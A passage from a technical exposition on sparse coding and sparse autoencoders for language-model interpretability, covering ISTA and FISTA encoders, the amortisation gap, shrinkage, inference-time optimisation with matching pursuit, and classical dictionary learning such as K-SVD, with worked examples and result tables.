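The answer is to move $u_i$ towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and to stop at zero if it would cross. Classical sparse coding allows weights of either sign, as Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out. If weights can't be negative, the whole step becomes

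$$z\leftarrow\text{ReLU}\bigl(z+\eta D^\top(x-Dz)-\eta\lambda\bigr).$$

Because the simpler function never lies below the true one, no step can increase $F$. After $t$ steps starting from a code of zeros, $F$ exceeds its minimum by at most $\|D\|^2\|z^*\|_2^2/(2t)$, where $z^*$ is the best code.

FISTA, the fast version that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. It takes the same step, but from a point slightly beyond the current code in the direction of the last change,

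$$y=z_t+\beta_t(z_t-z_{t-1}),$$

with $\beta_t$ rising from 0 towards 1 on a fixed schedule. Its bound is $2\|D\|^2\|z^*\|_2^2/(t+1)^2$. To make the guaranteed error a hundred times smaller, ISTA needs a hundred times as many steps and FISTA about ten times as many.

Unlike a greedy solver, both algorithms can drop an atom at any step. But the user sets $\lambda$ rather than the number of active atoms, and has to try different values to reach a particular L0.

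### An encoder is one step of ISTA

Start from $z=0$ and take one non-negative step:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(\eta D^\top x-\eta\lambda).$$

This is an SAE encoder with $W_{\text{enc}}=\eta D^\top$ and every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ equal to $-\eta\lambda$. Its weights are tied, meaning that the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder, up to a scale factor. An ordinary SAE can learn the encoder's directions and a separate threshold for each atom, but it still takes only this one step.

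The four-atom example from the discussion of matching pursuit shows what stopping there costs. The true code is $(3,2,1,0)$, and the atoms' inner products with the activation are 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 0.5. For this dictionary $\|D\|^2=2$, so the longest step that the guarantee permits is 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, ISTA halves the inner products, subtracts 0.5 and sets negative values to zero:

| | Code | $F$ |
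|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 12.5 |
| 1 step (the encoder) | (1.75, 1.5, 1.25, 0) | 5.53 |
| 2 steps | (1.94, 1.5, 1.06, 0) | 5.41 |
| 5 steps | (2.26, 1.5, 0.74, 0) | 5.28 |
| 10 steps | (2.44, 1.5, 0.56, 0) | 5.25 |
| Minimum of $F$ | (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | 5.25 |
| True code | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 6 |

The first step finds the right support and covers 96% of the distance to the minimum of $F$, but the weights are still in the wrong proportions. The true weights are in the ratio 3:2:1, while the encoder's are in the ratio 7:6:5 because each inner product includes a contribution from the other two active atoms. Rescaling the weights doesn't change their ratio. An encoder matrix of exactly $D^\top$, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, corresponds to a step size of 1. With the same penalty it would return $(3.5,3,2.5,0)$, whose weights are too large overall and in the same 7:6:5 ratio.

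Later steps correct this because they use the residual. ISTA's remaining error shrinks by a quarter at each step, so it takes 17 steps to bring every weight within 0.01 of the minimum. After six steps ISTA is still off by 0.18 on the first and third weights, and FISTA by 0.03. (FISTA then overshoots slightly, which is normal for a method with momentum.)

There is a middle ground between one step and many. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed LISTA, or learned ISTA, which runs a small fixed number of steps and trains their matrices. A step of ISTA has the form

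$$z\leftarrow\text{ReLU}(Wx+Sz-\theta),\qquad W=\eta D^\top,\quad S=I-\eta D^\top D .$$

LISTA learns $W$, $S$ and the thresholds $\theta$ from examples whose codes a slow solver has already computed, so that a few trained steps can replace many ordinary ones. The original version used signed weights. Such a network is called an "unrolled" solver, and with a single step from zero it reduces to an SAE encoder. The matrix $S$ has a row and a column for every atom, so a dictionary of 16,384 atoms requires about 268 million entries. Using LISTA at the scale of current SAEs would require a more compact version.

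### The amortisation gap and shrinkage

Amortising a computation means training one function to predict its result, so that the cost of training spreads over all later uses. The price is the amortisation gap. For an encoder $f$ and an objective $F$ it is the average over activations of

$$F\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)-\min_z F(x,z).$$

In the example, the gap is $5.53-5.25=0.28$. Mencattini and colleagues, who define an SAE as an amortised solution to the sparse coding problem, note that the gap disappears only if the family of encoders includes one that returns the best code for every activation and training finds such an encoder. A measured gap can therefore come from the architecture or from poor training, and papers don't always separate the two.

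The bottom row of the table shows a different error. The true code reconstructs the activation perfectly but scores 6, worse than the encoder's 5.53. Closing the amortisation gap leads to $(2.5,1.5,0.5,0)$, in which every active weight is 0.5 too small. This shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty in the objective, so even a perfect solver produces it. The reconstruction is also too short, with a length of 3.8 compared with the activation's 5.

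Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured the effect in trained SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a number $\gamma$ that compares the length of the reconstructions with the correct length, where 1 means no bias. For ordinary SAEs on a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty increased.

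The obvious fix is to keep the support and refit the weights without the penalty. In the example, this gives exactly $(3,2,1,0)$. It may not be enough for a trained SAE, because the encoder and decoder also learned their directions under the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report evidence that rescaling the weights afterwards doesn't undo all the damage.

Their own solution, the gated SAE, computes two versions of the encoder's output from the same directions. One determines which atoms are active and the other sets their weights, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs had $\gamma$ close to 1 and needed about half as many active atoms for a comparable reconstruction. Human raters who didn't know which SAE an atom came from scored the gated atoms 0.13 higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be chance.

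Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs address shrinkage, but they still predict the code in one pass, so the amortisation gap remains. Running FISTA to convergence on an L1 objective removes the gap but keeps the shrinkage.

### What a single pass cannot do

Could a well-trained encoder close the gap, given enough data? O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that in general it can't. Their theorem has four premises:

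1. Each activation is an exact sum $x=Dz$ with at most $k$ active features, where $k$ is at least 2, and every combination of up to $k$ features can occur.
2. The dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, $m>d$.
3. The dictionary has the restricted isometry property and $d$ is at least $k\log(m/k)$.
4. The encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU.

The conclusion is that the encoder gets some codes wrong, whatever its weights.

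The proof asks what a perfect encoder would have to look like. Their version omits the encoder's bias, but the argument is just as short with it. Let $P=W_{\text{enc}}D$, so that $P_{ij}$ is the amount that one unit of feature $j$ adds to the reading for atom $i$. If feature $i$ is active alone with weight $s_i$, a perfect encoder needs

$$s_iP_{ii}+b_i=s_i .$$

If feature $j$ joins it with weight $s_j$, the reading for atom $i$ must stay the same:

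$$s_iP_{ii}+s_jP_{ij}+b_i=s_i .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $P_{ij}=0$ for every pair, so $P$ is diagonal. When $j$ is active alone, the reading for atom $i$ is $b_i$. This can't be positive, because the ReLU would then give the inactive atom $i$ a nonzero code. So $P_{ii}=1-b_i/s_i$ is at least 1, and $P$ has rank $m$ because none of its diagonal entries are zero. But $P$ is also the product of a matrix with $d$ columns and a matrix with $d$ rows, so its rank is at most $d$. Since $d$ is smaller than $m$, this is a contradiction, and no such encoder exists.

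This contradiction does not depend on Premise 3, which ensures that *some* method could recover every code, so that the failure is due to the encoder and not the problem. The contradiction hardly depends on the ReLU either. If weights can vary, the same two equations rule out TopK and JumpReLU encoders, since these also pass on the reading of an active atom unchanged. The argument does not apply to encoders with a second hidden layer or a second step, which is why O'Neill and colleagues exempt LISTA and other iterative methods.

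Real activations violate premise 1, which requires every pair of features to occur together at least sometimes. If two features never do, $P_{ij}$ can be negative, and an encoder can exploit that. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, a ReLU encoder was perfect as long as only one feature was active at a time.

The theorem also concerns only exact recovery of every code and doesn't give the size of the encoder's error, so an error of one part in a million would be consistent with it. Earlier papers had shown that a ReLU autoencoder that starts close enough to the true dictionary recovers the support of most randomly drawn codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about recovering all codes. One has to use the bounds on linear accessibility or measure the error to find its size.

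### Stronger encoders on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues compared four ways of computing the code on artificial activations with 8 dimensions, made from 16 atoms of which three were active at a time. The first was the ordinary SAE encoder, and the second was an MLP encoder, which has at least one extra hidden layer. The third, which they called "sparse coding", minimised the L1 objective by gradient descent for each activation, with a dictionary learned the same way. The fourth kept a trained SAE's dictionary and optimised the codes afterwards. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient.

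They first trained the encoders on the true codes, with no dictionary involved, which makes this the cleanest test of the architecture. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, finished about 0.1 ahead of the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly bigger in a larger version with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples.

The MLPs need more computation per training step than the SAE encoder. Whatever their width, they passed the SAE encoder's final score after about the same total computation, roughly $3\times10^{14}$ operations in the larger experiment. With less computation than that, the SAE encoder was the better choice.

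When the true dictionary was given and the codes had to be inferred, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the code for each activation scored highest.

When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, optimising the codes on an SAE's dictionary no longer beat the SAE's own encoder. The two did about equally well, which is early evidence that a better solver can't make up for a wrong dictionary. Full sparse coding scored over 10% higher on the codes than the other three methods, using about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units. On the dictionary, sparse coding and the MLPs both scored about 10% higher than the SAE. These runs used only 1,024 training samples, very few for SAE training.

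Sparse coding kept its lead over the SAE across nearly all the tested combinations of the numbers of atoms, dimensions and active features. The lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts recovery is possible. It narrowed when some features were much more common than others, a condition closer to real text.

The paper describes the true weights as draws from a normal distribution, so about half of them would be negative. A ReLU encoder can't output negative weights, so if sparse coding could, part of its lead is unrelated to amortisation. The comparison between SAE and MLP encoders doesn't have this problem. The result may also understate sparse coding's lead, because it used basic gradient descent. Recovery of both the codes and the dictionary improved further with least-angle regression, a classical solver for the same L1 problem.

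### A stronger encoder on GPT-2

They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 9, using 406 million tokens of web text. One used a standard encoder, and another used an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units. For the third, they computed codes with a locally competitive algorithm, another iterative solver for the L1 problem, which they ran for 100 steps per batch.

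GPT-4o wrote a description of each atom based on the ten tokens that activated the atom most and the output words the atom promoted. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the atom. The atom's F1 score combines the fraction of positive predictions that were correct with the fraction of activating examples that the second copy identified. The medians cover 500 atoms per method.

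| | Standard encoder | MLP encoder | Iterative solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Atoms never active | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 of descriptions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder reconstructed activations better with fewer active atoms, and its atoms were much easier to describe. This goes against the common expectation that a more powerful encoder would find features that are harder to describe. The size of the improvement is hard to explain, and O'Neill and colleagues say it needs investigation. The test used only each atom's strongest activations, on which most methods do best.

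The third column is weak evidence about how iterative solvers perform in general. None of the solver's weights were exactly zero, so its L0 depends on a cut-off of $10^{-5}$. It also had half as many active atoms, so a larger error is expected. The paper attributes the solver's mediocre F1 score to poor tuning, which is plausible but untested.

### Discarding the encoder and keeping the dictionary

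Gradient pursuit came to this field from an experiment Lewis Smith ran at Google DeepMind in 2024. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) credits the DeepMind team as the first to apply it to the frozen dictionary of an SAE.

Smith wanted to judge the dictionary separately from the encoder. An SAE's loss recovered depends on both, so a poor score could come from either. He took SAEs that the team had trained with different L1 penalties on the MLP of a one-layer language model, discarded their encoders and computed new codes with non-negative gradient pursuit. Replacing the encoder this way is known as inference-time optimisation. Gradient pursuit stops at the number of atoms the user chooses, so he could test each dictionary at many values of L0, whereas an SAE with its own encoder gives only one.

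At the same L0, gradient pursuit recovered clearly more of the loss than the original encoders did. As a control, Smith ran it on a random dictionary of the same size, and the results were very poor. The solver's good sparse reconstructions therefore depend on the trained atoms, not just on having a large set of directions.

More surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99 under its own encoder, even when gradient pursuit could use only a few atoms. At 20 active atoms, a dictionary trained with about 100 active recovered more of the loss than one trained with 20. Smith saw the same pattern at other places in the network and in larger models. He also saw it without gradient pursuit, when he kept the original encoder and zeroed all but its largest outputs. He suggested that it may be better to train at a higher L0 than people want to use, then make the codes sparser.

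Why this happens isn't settled. A strong L1 penalty may pull the atoms away from their best directions, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected, and a weaker penalty would pull them less. But a higher loss recovered doesn't mean that the atoms match the true features. In the synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, the TopK SAE with more active atoms recovered far fewer of the true features.

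Smith also compared the two sets of weights for one interpretable atom, in an SAE with an L0 of about 40. When the encoder gave the atom a large weight, gradient pursuit generally did too. When the weight was small, the two barely correlated, and the methods often used different atoms. He didn't know whether weak activations are mostly noise or whether the methods detect faint but real features differently. He checked a few atoms by hand and found their activations about equally interpretable under both methods, but the comparison was not blind or systematic.

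### Better atoms or better small weights?

This disagreement led a reader to object that gradient pursuit might mostly be relearning the encoder. The extra loss recovered would then come from uninterpretable adjustments to small weights, which improve the reconstruction without identifying features any better. The reader proposed testing this by setting all weights below some threshold to zero in both codes and checking whether gradient pursuit still does better.

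Smith expected gradient pursuit to beat the encoder. He had already tried keeping the encoder's choice of atoms and optimising only their weights, and he had tried rescaling the encoder's weights to correct for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it must also choose atoms that reconstruct better. He added that a threshold on the weights would hurt the encoder more. An SAE encoder produces many weights close to zero because interference activates atoms that aren't needed, while gradient pursuit usually gives a sizeable weight to any atom it selects.

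That answers the objection only for reconstruction. It doesn't show that the chosen atoms are better for interpretation, which Smith said was hard to judge. Whether they are more faithful to the network is a separate dispute. Smith also admitted that the algorithm has an odd bias against atoms that resemble those already in the code. After each step the residual is nearly perpendicular to the atoms already chosen, so a similar atom is unlikely to be selected, even if the network represents both features at once.

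Later measurements by Mendoza-Smith roughly separate the effect of choosing atoms from the effect of setting their weights. On the small model Pythia-70M, he compared a TopK encoder that selects 64 atoms with a version of OMP that can pick any number of atoms per step and then refits their weights. When OMP picks all 64 at once, it selects atoms almost the way the encoder does, and the two supports overlap by about 82%. Most of the difference between the two methods then comes from the refit. The error below is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation.

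| Method | Relative error | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.570 | 1,799,000 |
| OMP, 64 atoms per step | 0.546 | 689,000 |
| OMP, 16 atoms per step | 0.489 | 215,000 |
| OMP, 4 atoms per step | 0.465 | 54,000 |
| OMP, 1 atom per step | 0.458 | 13,000 |

Refitting the weights accounts for 0.024 of the total improvement of 0.112, or about a fifth. The rest comes from selecting atoms in stages and checking the residual between them. These figures are from one training run with an unusual kind of dictionary, but they agree with Smith's reply. With the same dictionary, selecting four atoms in each of 16 steps, instead of one in each of 64, comes within 0.007 of the full algorithm and runs four times as fast.

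### Orthogonal matching pursuit on Qwen and Llama

The unusual dictionaries are called expander SAEs. Each atom has only a few non-zero entries, in random positions that stay fixed during training, whereas an atom in an ordinary dictionary has a value for every dimension of the activation. This saves storage. With seven entries per atom, a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B has 293 times fewer learned values than a dense one. The encoder applies the transpose of the decoder and then TopK, so it is close to a single solver step of the kind derived above.

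Mendoza-Smith trained such SAEs at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B with 64 active atoms, then replaced the encoder with OMP without changing the dictionary. For comparison, he included dense dictionaries with fewer atoms, so that the number of learned values was the same. The table gives the loss recovered, averaged over three runs.

| Dictionary | Qwen, encoder | Qwen, OMP | Llama, encoder | Llama, OMP |
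|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, 7 entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 atoms, 30 entries each | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 16,384 atoms, 102 entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 dense atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| 816 dense atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

OMP helped in every case, with gains of 0.014 to 0.118 on the expander dictionaries and 0.003 to 0.007 on the dense ones. The theorem about encoders may partly explain why the gains were smaller on the dense dictionaries. These have far fewer atoms than dimensions, so a linear encoder could in principle recover every weight exactly, leaving little for a solver to improve.

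For the smaller pair of dictionaries, the results support the paper's conclusion that most of the difference between the two kinds at equal storage comes from the encoders. On Llama, the 240 dense atoms led the 30-entry expander by 0.060 with encoders but by only 0.007 with OMP, the better solver, and on Qwen the expander moved slightly ahead with OMP. The conclusion doesn't hold for the larger pair. With OMP, the lead of the 816 dense atoms over the 102-entry expander fell from 0.115 to 0.082 on Llama and from 0.026 to 0.019 on Qwen, so over 70% of it remained.

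OMP also did not make up for a weak dictionary. A dense dictionary with all 16,384 atoms and its ordinary encoder recovered 0.983 of the loss on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama, more than anything in the table. Qwen's loss rises from 2.29 to about 4.6 with the seven-entry dictionary and its encoder, to about 3.6 with OMP, and to about 2.5 with the full dense SAE.

Mendoza-Smith didn't report OMP on the full dense dictionaries of these two models, the experiment that would matter most to users of SAEs. He did run it on a full dense dictionary for Pythia-70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, where it reduced the relative error by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gap therefore also exists for an uncompressed dictionary, at least for reconstruction.

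It is less clear how much of the gain from OMP comes from the architecture. All these SAEs were trained for about six epochs on just 200,000 activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. A longer training run might produce better encoders and shrink the gain.

On the Pythia-70M expander dictionaries, OMP cut the encoder's error by 15–25%. Two other standard algorithms, which revise the whole support at each step, achieved only part of that reduction, although they are usually competitive on textbook problems. Mendoza-Smith suspects that they perform poorly on activations that aren't exactly sparse in the learned dictionary.

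### Run times

All run times were measured for Pythia-70M on a single Nvidia A10G graphics card. With the dense dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 64 active per token, the encoder processed about 2.2 million tokens per second and OMP processed 207. At those rates, a million tokens would take the encoder under half a second and OMP about 80 minutes. With the seven-entry expander dictionary, the encoder was 135 times faster than OMP, down from almost 11,000 times, because multiplying by the expander's atoms takes less computation and the atoms rarely overlap.

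OMP's 64 dictionary multiplications account for only a factor of about 64 in its 11,000-fold slowdown. Most of the remaining factor of about 170 presumably comes from solving least-squares problems and moving data. Gradient pursuit avoids the least-squares problems, so it should be much faster on a dense dictionary, but Mendoza-Smith didn't time it. He recommends the encoder for processing text as it arrives and OMP for offline analysis of heavily compressed dictionaries.

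## Learning the dictionary without an autoencoder

Most of the solver comparisons so far used dictionaries from SAEs. Classical dictionary learning has no encoder. It starts with arbitrary atoms, solves for the codes of all the activations, adjusts the atoms to better reconstruct the activations from those codes, and repeats the last two steps until the error stops falling.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

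With the activations as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes as the columns of $Z$, the dictionary learning problem is to minimise

$$\|X-DZ\|_F^2 ,$$

under the same limits on sparsity and atom length as before. Each half of the alternation is manageable on its own. With $D$ fixed, each code is a separate sparse approximation problem. With $Z$ fixed, finding $D$ is ordinary least squares. The alternation can still settle in a poor local minimum.

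A familiar special case is k-means clustering. If each code could contain only one non-zero weight, and that weight had to be 1, the first half would assign each activation to its nearest atom and the second half would move each atom to the mean of its activations. (The atoms would then need to be free to have any length.)

The method of optimal directions, which Kjersti Engan and colleagues published in 1999, updates the whole dictionary at once. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to $D$ to zero gives

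$$D=XZ^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1},$$

and the method then rescales every atom to length one.

K-SVD, published by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein in 2006, updates one atom at a time. For atom $j$, let $\Omega_j$ be the set of activations whose codes use it. Subtracting what all the other atoms contribute to those activations leaves

$$E_j=X_{\Omega_j}-\sum_{l\ne j}d_l\,z_{l,\Omega_j},$$

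where $z_{l,\Omega_j}$ is the row of atom $l$'s weights on them. If the other atoms and their weights were correct, every column of $E_j$ would be a multiple of the missing atom. K-SVD therefore looks for the single direction $d$ and the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|E_j-d\,w^\top\|_F^2,\qquad \|d\|_2=1 .$$

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of $E_j$. The new atom is the first left singular vector, and the new weights are the first right singular vector times the largest singular value. Activations outside $\Omega_j$ keep a weight of zero, so the codes stay sparse.

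Suppose two activations use the atom $(1,0)$, and the other atoms leave $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ unexplained. The best weights for the current atom are 2 and 1, with a squared error of 5. The method of optimal directions keeps these weights and changes only the atom, which moves to $(1,0.8)$ before rescaling and lowers the error to 1.8. K-SVD changes both the atom and the weights, choosing $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with a weight of 2.12 for both activations, which lowers the error to 1.

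Online dictionary learning, which Julien Mairal and colleagues introduced in 2009, doesn't need to keep the activations. Both matrices in the method of optimal directions are sums over activations,

$$A=ZZ^\top=\sum_i z_iz_i^\top,\qquad B=XZ^\top=\sum_i x_iz_i^\top ,$$

so a program can solve for the code of a new activation, add its contribution to $A$ and $B$, and discard it. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the $j$th columns of $A$ and $B$, the program then updates each atom in turn,

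$$d_j\leftarrow d_j+\frac{1}{A_{jj}}\,(b_j-Da_j),$$

and shortens it if its length exceeds one. Without that limit, this is the best possible atom $j$ given the other atoms and the stored sums. Some of the codes in the sums come from older versions of the dictionary, which matters less as the dictionary settles.

For 16,384 atoms, $ZZ^\top$ has 268 million entries and inverting it takes roughly $m^3\approx4\times10^{12}$ operations. A current GPU can do that in seconds, but a million atoms would require a trillion entries and $10^{18}$ operations. The online method avoids the inversion but still stores $A$, and one pass over the atoms takes about $dm^2$ operations. K-SVD stores no such matrix, but it must decompose a separate matrix for each atom. These decompositions must run in sequence because each update uses the atoms that earlier updates changed.

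All three methods also run an iterative solver on every activation in every round, whereas an SAE needs one matrix multiplication. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier K-SVD implementations had reached only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Activation sets have thousands of dimensions and at least millions of samples.

### Word vectors and BERT

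Word vectors were small enough for the classical algorithms. A vocabulary has only tens or hundreds of thousands of words, and each has a single vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, wanted to know what that vector contains when a word has several meanings. "Tie" can be a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They proposed that its vector is approximately

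$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3v_{\text{tie3}}+\cdots ,$$

where the vectors on the right are those the senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence by hand. Under a simple statistical model of text, they proved that each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new vectors for them. With 1,000 merged pairs, the vectors from the embedding method GloVe had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. The average fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs.

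The equation alone doesn't determine the sense vectors, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $v_{\text{tie}}$. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making words share directions. The garment sense of "tie" should resemble "shoe" and "jacket", so all three words could use one "clothing" direction. They used alternating minimisation to write each word vector as a sparse sum of atoms from a shared set of about 2,000. The set is far smaller than the vocabulary, so most atoms have to appear in the sums for many words. On standard tests of finding word senses, they report results competitive with earlier methods that gave each sense its own vector.

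A word vector mixes all of a word's senses, whereas a transformer activation belongs to one occurrence of the word in one context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) applied dictionary learning to these activations two years before the SAE papers of 2023. They learned a single dictionary for the outputs of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model with 768-dimensional activations. They reasoned that each layer adds to the output of the layers below, so the same directions should persist from layer to layer.

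They computed non-negative codes with FISTA, which took about 1,000 steps to converge, and updated the dictionary on batches of 200 activations. They gave common words less weight in the update so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate. To see where in the network an atom mattered, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer.

One atom separated "left" as a verb from its other uses. At the input, the atom's weight was about the same for both. By layer 4, the weight alone identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech and 94.1% for a conventional tagger. The comparison slightly favors the atom, because the threshold on its weight came from labelled examples of "left", while the taggers have to handle every word.

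Other atoms responded to patterns that spanned several words. One was active on measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as inches then centimetres. None of its 200 strongest activations at layer 6 had this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another atom responded to lists of adjectives. Its weight was 9.5 on one of its top examples, 9.2 after Yun and colleagues swapped in different adjectives, and 5.3 after they masked most of the adjectives. Its weight was zero on an unrelated sentence with a quotation mark. They also found atoms for the opening of a biography and for text that repeats itself, whatever the repeated words are.

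Most of this evidence comes from each atom's strongest activations and from atoms the team chose to display. It does show that a method without an autoencoder can find the kind of directions people now associate with SAEs.

### K-SVD for language models

Valentin and colleagues made K-SVD fast enough for current language models. Their version, DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD), changes both of the algorithm's alternating steps.

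For the codes they use plain matching pursuit. After it selects atom $i$ with inner product $g_i$, the inner products $D^\top r$ of all atoms with the residual change to

$$D^\top r-g_i\,D^\top d_i .$$

The vector $D^\top d_i$ is a column of $D^\top D$, which is the same for every activation. So the program computes $D^\top D$ and $D^\top X$ once, and each step afterwards only finds the largest entry of a vector and subtracts a column. Solving for one code usually takes less than a millisecond.

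128 processor threads each update a different atom at the same time and then exchange the results. Standard K-SVD updates atoms one after another, but Valentin and colleagues saw no significant loss in convergence speed from updating them in parallel. K-SVD needs only the first singular vector of $E_j$, so they compute it from the $d\times d$ matrix $E_jE_j^\top$, whose size doesn't depend on the number of activations. Each round uses a fresh batch of 65,536 activations instead of the whole data set.

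The DB-KSVD experiments used 40 rounds on 2.6 million activations from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. With 4,096 atoms and 20 active per activation, a run took about 8 minutes. Extrapolating from a smaller problem gives an estimate of over 30 days for ordinary K-SVD. A round took 5 seconds with 20 active atoms and 11 seconds with 40, but 338 seconds with 80, because each atom then occurs in more activations and the matrices $E_j$ become wider. With 16,384 atoms and 80 active, a round took only 42 seconds. These timings compare DB-KSVD with K-SVD, not with SAE training.

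To judge the dictionaries, they used six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs:

- loss recovered;
- how well a language model can describe the atoms;
- absorption, in which an atom for a general property stays silent because a more specific atom has taken over some of its cases;
- sparse probing, which uses the weights of a few atoms to predict labels such as the topic of a text;
- whether removing a few atoms rids a classifier of a misleading cue;
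- whether changing atoms can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on every test except the descriptions and one setting of sparse probing. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on the descriptions. With 16,384 atoms, it did much better on absorption than almost all the SAEs. The paper shows these scores only in charts.

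The smaller dictionaries contained many nearly identical atoms, which Valentin and colleagues suspect made the atoms harder to describe. They tried a "Matryoshka" variant, in which a small group of atoms fits the activations first and larger groups then fit what remains. The variant reduced the overlap and improved the descriptions, but slightly reduced the loss recovered. In the larger dictionaries, which already had less overlap, it didn't improve the descriptions much. Both results are consistent with their explanation, but the variant changes more than the overlap.

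Exact scores are available for a vision model, Meta's DINOv2. Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with those of a TopK SAE, using the model's summaries of 1.3 million images. They computed the codes for both with matching pursuit, so that only the dictionaries differed. Each cell gives the SAE's score first and DB-KSVD's second.

| Model and active atoms | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one atom | Descriptions |
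|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.781 / 0.796 |
| Small, 32 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.723 / 0.817 |
| Small, 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.924 / 0.861 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| Base, 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.794 / 0.804 |
| Base, 32 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.797 / 0.802 |
| Base, 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.942 / 0.926 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better in every comparison, but the SAE's best single atom was always better at recognising an image category. The difference nearly disappeared with five atoms per category, so DB-KSVD seems to spread a category over several atoms, which is a drawback if the goal is one atom per concept. Part of its lead in reconstruction may come from using more negative weights (about half, against about 5% for the SAE), since one atom used with both signs can replace two atoms used with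 only one sign each.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. An equally good explanation is that both fall short of that limit by a similar amount. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B.

### A synthetic test with new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the comparison on artificial activations, where the true dictionary is known. Each code has at most $k$ active latents, with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix maps the codes to fewer dimensions. The task is to decide whether the weight of latent 1 is above 0.5.

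The training and test data were also designed to differ in which latents occur together. Latent 1 occurs only with latents from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with latents from the second half in the test data. Every latent occurs in training, so only the combinations are new. A method that has found latent 1 itself should still work on the test data, while one that relies on the latents that accompany it in training should not.

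Linear classifiers are vulnerable to this kind of shift, as the three atoms 120 degrees apart show. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, and a probe must detect when $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. A probe whose dot products with the three atoms are 1, 0 and −1 outputs $z_1$ on the first pair and $-z_3$ on the second, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every training example correctly. When features 1 and 3 appear together, it outputs $z_1-z_3$. If both weights are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy of such a classifier for other angles between the atoms.

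The experiments compared several ways of getting the codes. An "oracle" ran FISTA with the true dictionary to show how well a solver can do when the atoms are right. DL-FISTA learned its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates. The comparison also included ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit SAEs, and a linear probe trained on the raw activations. The main scores were the mean correlation coefficient and the accuracy on new combinations.

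The oracle succeeded at every size from 50 to 10,000 latents, with about 97% accuracy on new combinations. Its mean correlation was at least 0.95 according to the results section, but at least 0.83 according to the conclusion. Either way, the activations contain enough information to recover the codes.

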